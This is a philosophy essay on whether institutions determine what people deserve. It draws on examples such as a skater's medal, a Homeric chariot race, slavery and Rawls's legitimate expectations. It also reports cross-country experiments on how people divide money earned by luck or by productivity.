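
### The skater's medal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a skater, Nancy, who follows all the rules of her sport and wins a competition. She seems to deserve the gold medal. But if nobody had invented competitive skating, there would be no medal to deserve. And if the officials had given more marks for artistry and fewer for jumps, another skater might have deserved the medal.

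The simplest explanation is that actual institutions determine what people deserve. On Feldman and Skow's version of this view, a person deserves something because of a certain feature if and only if an institution in her society governs her, its rules give that thing to people with that feature, and she has the feature. Nancy deserves the gold medal, on this view, because she skated best by the rules of an existing sport, and those rules give the medal to the best skater.

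This fits the medal, but it doesn't cover everything athletes deserve. Feldman and Skow also describe an athlete who trains for years and makes sacrifices to do so, but the organizers cancel the competition at the last minute. She seems to have deserved a chance to compete, although no rule promised her one.

The rules can also give a prize to someone other than the person who deserved it. Weinreb's *The Complete Idea of Justice* (1984) discusses a chariot race in Homer's *Iliad*. Achilles has promised a mare to whoever comes second, and Antilochus does. Eumelus, the best driver, comes last because the goddess Athena has broken his yoke. Achilles feels sorry for him and proposes giving him the mare instead. Antilochus protests that the mare belongs to the man who came second, though Achilles may give Eumelus something even more valuable from his own stores. Weinreb thinks everyone must agree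 with Antilochus, leaving aside that he turns out to have cheated. Still, Achilles' pity makes sense only if Eumelus deserved better than the rules gave him.

Whether a winner deserves her medal also depends on what the rules reward. If they gave the medal to the skater with the highest number on her back, she would be entitled to it, but hardly anyone would say she deserved it. Nancy deserves hers partly because the rules reward skating well. People invented the sport and decided how to score it, but given those rules, they don't decide whether she skated well.

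### The slave's labor

The view that actual institutions determine what people deserve fails when the institutions are evil. Suppose a society's rules require strong, healthy slaves to work in the cotton fields without pay. On this view, such slaves deserve to be forced to work there. Feldman and Skow call this "as preposterous as it is offensive", and nearly all philosophers reject the view.

The view that institutions decide what people deserve goes wrong by treating desert as the same thing as entitlement, so nobody could complain that the rules themselves give people what they don't deserve. On this view, an American slave who said in 1850 that he didn't deserve his treatment would have been mistaken, and would have been right only from 1865, when the Constitution changed.

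A defender of the view that institutions decide what is deserved might reply that slavery doesn't govern slaves, because they never accepted it. But if an institution governs only the people who accept it, a thief could avoid deserving punishment by refusing to recognize the law. The defender could say instead that courts are fair and slavery isn't, but that appeals to a standard beyond the existing rules.

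### Better rules than the existing ones

We could instead say that people deserve whatever they would get under *ideal* institutions. An ideal society presumably has no slaves, and it might help a decent person who has had a run of terrible luck, even if no actual institution does.

But if an institution is ideal because it gives people what they deserve, the explanation is circular. We would have to know what workers deserve before we could tell which rules are ideal, so we could not use those rules to find out what workers deserve.

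We can avoid the circle by defining the ideal rules as those that produce the most welfare, but then slavery could again count as deserved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has 1,000 people, and that forcing ten of them to work takes 50 units of welfare from each of the ten and gives one unit to each of the other 990. The total gain is 990 units and the total loss is 500. If no other arrangement did better, the ideal rules would make the ten slaves, and the ten would deserve it even if nobody ever adopted those rules. Defenders can reply that slavery never works out this well in reality, which is surely true, but we don't need to check the totals before deciding that the ten don't deserve to be slaves.

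Nancy's case is also a problem for the ideal account. Feldman and Skow suppose that the best possible skating rules would require a seven-minute free program, six minutes of figures, and team uniforms with full-length trousers. Nancy competed under slightly different rules that were still reasonable. The ideal rules wouldn't give her the medal for what she did that night, so on this account she can't deserve it.

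Basing desert on actual rules therefore gives the right answer about the skater but the wrong one about the slave. Basing it on ideal rules gives a poor answer about the skater, and the right one about the slave only if the calculations happen to favour it. A natural fix is to say that people deserve what actual rules assign them, as long as those rules are fair enough.

### Rawls's legitimate expectations

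Rawls held something like this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although he preferred to speak of entitlements. He thought that people who do what just institutions encourage acquire claims to the rewards those institutions offer. He called these claims *legitimate expectations*.

If the members of Nadia's furniture workshop agree in January to pay bonuses by the chair, and she makes 100 chairs, she can legitimately expect $1,000. If they agree to pay by the hour, she can expect $600. As long as both schemes are just, there is no correct bonus for the members to discover when they choose between them. Rawls also denied that such claims depend on moral worth, so Nadia's lies to her colleagues don't reduce the bonus she can claim.

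A slaveholder expects labor from his slaves because the law entitles him to it, but his expectation isn't legitimate, because the law is unjust. Rawls kept the ideal account from being circular by explaining just institutions without using desert. He asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and allow unequal incomes only if these also benefited the worst off. They would reject slavery because any of them might turn out to be a slave.

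Rawls also discussed cases like that of Eumelus, where people sometimes say that the losing side deserved to win. He took them to mean that the losers showed more of the skills that the game calls for but were unlucky. That seems right, and it shows that what someone deserves can depend on an institution without being what the institution's rules award.

This is the best of the three accounts, but it covers only the claims that people have through institutions. A sick child deserves her parents' care whether or not any rule provides for it, and a rescuer deserves thanks from the man he pulls out of a river. Rawls was trying to say what makes a society's basic institutions just, so he didn't need to explain every claim of this kind. But anyone who argues that all desert depends on institutions would need to explain these claims or show that they aren't really claims of desert.

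### Scanlon on pay

Scanlon argues in "Giving Desert Its Due" (2013) and *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) that nobody deserves a higher income than others except through institutions justified on grounds other than desert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers whether moral merit, effort, a valuable contribution to society, or special talent could make some citizens deserve more. He argues that each one either isn't a basis for deserving money or can't explain why some people should get more than others.

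Like Feinberg, he starts from the attitudes that people deserve. A surgeon deserves admiration for her skill, for example, but it is hard to see why paying her three times as much as a nurse is the fitting way to express it.

Scanlon allows that if a country has a just system in which surgeons earn more, they deserve the extra money. But their desert would then depend on the system, so something else has to make the system just. Perhaps the higher pay persuades enough people to spend ten years in training.

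Feldman defends a desert theory in *Distributive Justice* (2016). He and Skow reply that citizens might deserve the system itself, since they need it and none of them could set one up alone. Desert would then justify the system, which in turn would justify the surgeon's salary.

The reply keeps desert fundamental to the explanation, but only by treating need as a basis for desert. If citizens need a system that badly, their need already seems a good reason to provide it, whether or not they also deserve it. Every citizen also deserves the same system for the same reason, so nothing about the surgeon herself makes her deserve more until the system exists. Scanlon therefore seems right about the size of salaries. His argument doesn't extend to gratitude or blame, which he thinks people deserve for what they do and are like, even without a system of rewards.

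### Americans and Norwegians divide other people's money

If institutions shape what people *think* is fair, people from countries with very different institutions should divide the same money differently. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared the United States, where incomes are very unequal, with Norway, where they are much less so.

The researchers hired 1,334 people through an online labor market to do short tasks, and matched them in pairs for each task. One worker in each pair first got $6 and the other got nothing. A spectator with no stake in the outcome then decided whether to move any of the money, and the workers really received whatever the spectator chose. There were 1,000 spectators from each country, and each spectator was randomly assigned to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In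 the second, the more productive worker had got it. In the third, a lottery had decided, but every dollar the spectator gave to the unlucky worker cost the lucky one two dollars.

Almås and her colleagues measured inequality on a scale from 0, where both workers got the same, to 1, where one got everything. They also estimated how many people in each country held each of three views of fairness. *Egalitarians* think both workers should get the same however the inequality arose. *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from productivity but reject inequality that comes from luck. *Libertarians* accept inequality from either source.

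| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Divided equally when a lottery decided | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Divided equally when productivity decided | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Average inequality in all three situations | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |

Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every situation, although both faced the same choices. The two countries differed more from each other than conservatives differed from everyone else within either country. But spectators in both countries accepted much more inequality when it came from productivity, and the share of meritocrats did not differ reliably. The countries differed mainly in how many people were egalitarians or libertarians.

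The cost of moving money made no reliable difference to spectators' choices in either country. This counts against the view that our ideas of fairness are really ideas about which rules produce the most welfare, since a spectator trying to maximise welfare should have cared how much money was lost in the transfer. Such a spectator would also have had no reason to treat the lottery winner differently from the more productive worker.

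The researchers estimated these shares indirectly, by comparing groups, because each spectator made only one choice, which wasn't enough to reveal a whole view of fairness. The spectators knew which worker had been more productive, but not by how much, or whether she had worked harder or was simply quicker. So we can't tell from the experiment whether they were rewarding effort, talent or contribution, which is the question that divides people about Nadia.

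### Sixty countries

In September 2026, Almås, Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Tungodden published a much larger version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* describes a study of 65,000 people in 60 countries, home to about 80 percent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup recruited the spectators in 2018, and they faced the same three situations. This time they could only leave the money alone, move a quarter of it or divide it equally. When redistribution had a cost, half of any money they moved was lost.

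*A global geography of justice*, an account of the 2025 working paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the worldwide averages for inequality: 0.37 when a lottery decided who got more, 0.42 when a lottery decided and moving money had a cost, and 0.68 when productivity decided. So people worldwide care a good deal about how a difference arose, and much less about the cost of removing it.

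The countries varied widely around these averages. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators left the most. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) found that people in different countries disagreed mostly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. According to AlphaGalileo, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by luck.

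The meritocratic view is largely Western, though many Western writers treat it as common sense. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that the share of meritocrats is small in China, India and many poorer countries. Across the 60 countries, this share has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person. They don't know why the two are correlated. People who live under institutions that reward performance may come to think such rewards are fair, partly because they want to see their own society as fair, as Lerner would expect. It may also be that people who already think such rewards are fair vote for those institutions.

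An American experiment described by Almås and colleagues provides some direct evidence that institutions can change people's views. It randomly assigned children aged three and four to a full-time preschool, a program that trained their parents, or neither. More than two years after the program ended, the children who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian than those who had received neither.

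Institutions may also affect what people count as luck. In *Market luck*, Yusof and Sartor (2025) found that Americans accept inequality more readily when it comes from luck in the market than from pure chance, although workers control neither. Results from two other countries pointed in the same direction. *The talent paradox* (2026), a news item from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes a study of the US population by Björn Bartling and colleagues. They found that people also accept inequality caused by talent more than inequality caused by luck, even after accounting for how much control they think people have over each. Many Americans therefore seem to side with Miller, who thought that Usain Bolt could deserve his medal without deserving his genes.

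### What the differences support

The experiments show that *opinions* about fairness differ, and opinions about desert very likely do too. But the experiments may exaggerate the disagreement about desert. A spectator who leaves $6 with the winner of a lottery need not think that he deserves it. She may think that he is entitled to it because he won, or that a stranger has no right to move it. Almås and colleagues accept that their "libertarians" are people who treat the starting distribution as fair.

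Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. Tungodden told Science Norway that luck can mean different things in different countries, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believed in karma might leave the money with the lottery winner because she thought he had earned it in an earlier life. A Norwegian meritocrat who came to share that belief might do the same. Until then, the two would have disagreed about how the universe works while sharing a view of what makes people deserving. People also agree closely on how to rank some serious crimes, so the variation has limits.

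It is also true that institutions determine some of what people deserve, but we know this from Nancy's medal and Nadia's bonus, and we would know it even if everyone in the world divided the $6 the same way.

The objection depends on the much stronger claim that there is *no desert apart from institutions*, and nothing in the experiments supports that claim. Children who go to school form different beliefs about the earth's age from those who don't, but its age doesn't depend on their schooling. The slave's case is strong evidence against the claim, because he doesn't deserve his labour even though his society's rules do everything rules can do to make it deserved.

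### Is there a fact about what the slave deserves?

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. They can say that slaveholders were mistaken, and that the mistake is easy to explain because slaveholders profited from it. On this view, opinions about desert are like opinions about the age of the earth, in that some are closer to the truth than others. People may get closer by learning more facts and setting aside their own interests.

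*Anti-realists* deny that there are such truths, and they have a good reply to the comparison. Geologists can settle disputes about the earth's age by examining rocks, but if two careful and impartial people disagree about whether generosity deserves more than courage, it is hard to say what they could examine to settle it.

Hume, in *Of Morals*, the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), argued that reason alone can't tell right from wrong. In his example, an acorn falls from an oak and grows into a sapling that eventually outgrows and kills its parent. Hume thought the relations between the two trees are the same as those between a murderer and the parent he kills, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. He concluded that wickedness can't be a relation that reason discovers, and that we feel it instead. He answered the objection that the murderer chose to kill by saying that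 a choice is only a different cause of the same relations.

That answer is too quick. The murderer knew who his victim was and meant to kill her, and most people think blame depends on such knowledge and intention. A realist can count both among the facts that make the murderer deserve blame. Hume has a better argument in the same chapter, that moral judgments move us to act and that reason alone never does. Realists have to deny one of these claims, and many do, but neither is obviously false.

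Even if Hume is right and human feelings are the source of desert, it doesn't follow that institutions decide what people deserve. An anti-realist can say that the slave doesn't deserve his labour, and that he wouldn't deserve it even if everyone approved of slavery. She is expressing her opposition to slavery, including in societies that approve of it. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn has defended this way of talking.

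The anti-realists who do support the objection are *relativists*, who think that what someone deserves depends on the standards of his society. They have to say that by the standards of a slave society, the slave deserved to work in the fields. It is also unclear whose standards count as the society's, since the slaves were members of it too and presumably didn't share their owners' opinion.

Weinreb thinks that without a community's conventions, we have no reason to prefer one principle of liberty or equality to another. But he also thinks that a complete idea of justice requires us to assume a natural order in which people are already placed as they deserve. Otherwise what people deserve and what they are entitled to will always conflict somewhere, as they did for Eumelus and Antilochus. We may have to believe in such an order to find the world completely just, but that isn't evidence that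 it exists, and a slaveholder could have used the same belief to justify slavery.

### How many perfectly just worlds are there?

Disagreement about what people deserve would not by itself make a perfectly just world less just, but its inhabitants might not recognize that it was just. Suppose visitors from Oslo and Shanghai both saw a world where lottery winners kept everything they won. One might call it unjust, and the other might see nothing wrong. If there is a fact about what the winners deserve, at most one of the visitors is right.

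If institutions also determine some of what people deserve, there are many perfectly just worlds. In one, the workshop pays Nadia by the chair, and in another it pays her by the hour. She gets exactly the bonus she deserves in both, but even a God who knew everyone's heart would need to know the workshop's rules to say how much that was. So people who wish for a perfectly just world haven't said which one they want. This doesn't make the happiness that Ann deserves for her good character depend on any rules.

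If desert depended entirely on existing institutions, a slave society would be perfectly just as long as its overseers followed the slave code exactly. And if Ann and Victor lived on separate islands where no institution had rules about illness, neither would deserve to be healthy or ill, so Ross's matched and mismatched worlds would be equally just. Someone might try to avoid these results by basing desert on whichever rules produce the most welfare. They would then have a reason to want a world where everyone gets what they deserve under those rules, but that reason would be welfare, and calling the world perfectly just would not add another.

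Rawls's view gives a more attractive result. A world with just institutions that honored everyone's legitimate expectations would have no slaves, and Nancy would get her medal. But Ann could still spend her life in pain from an illness that no doctor could treat, while Victor enjoyed perfect health. Nobody would have broken a promise to her or denied her a fair share of anything. Those who think something would still be wrong with that world are using an idea of desert that doesn't come from institutions.
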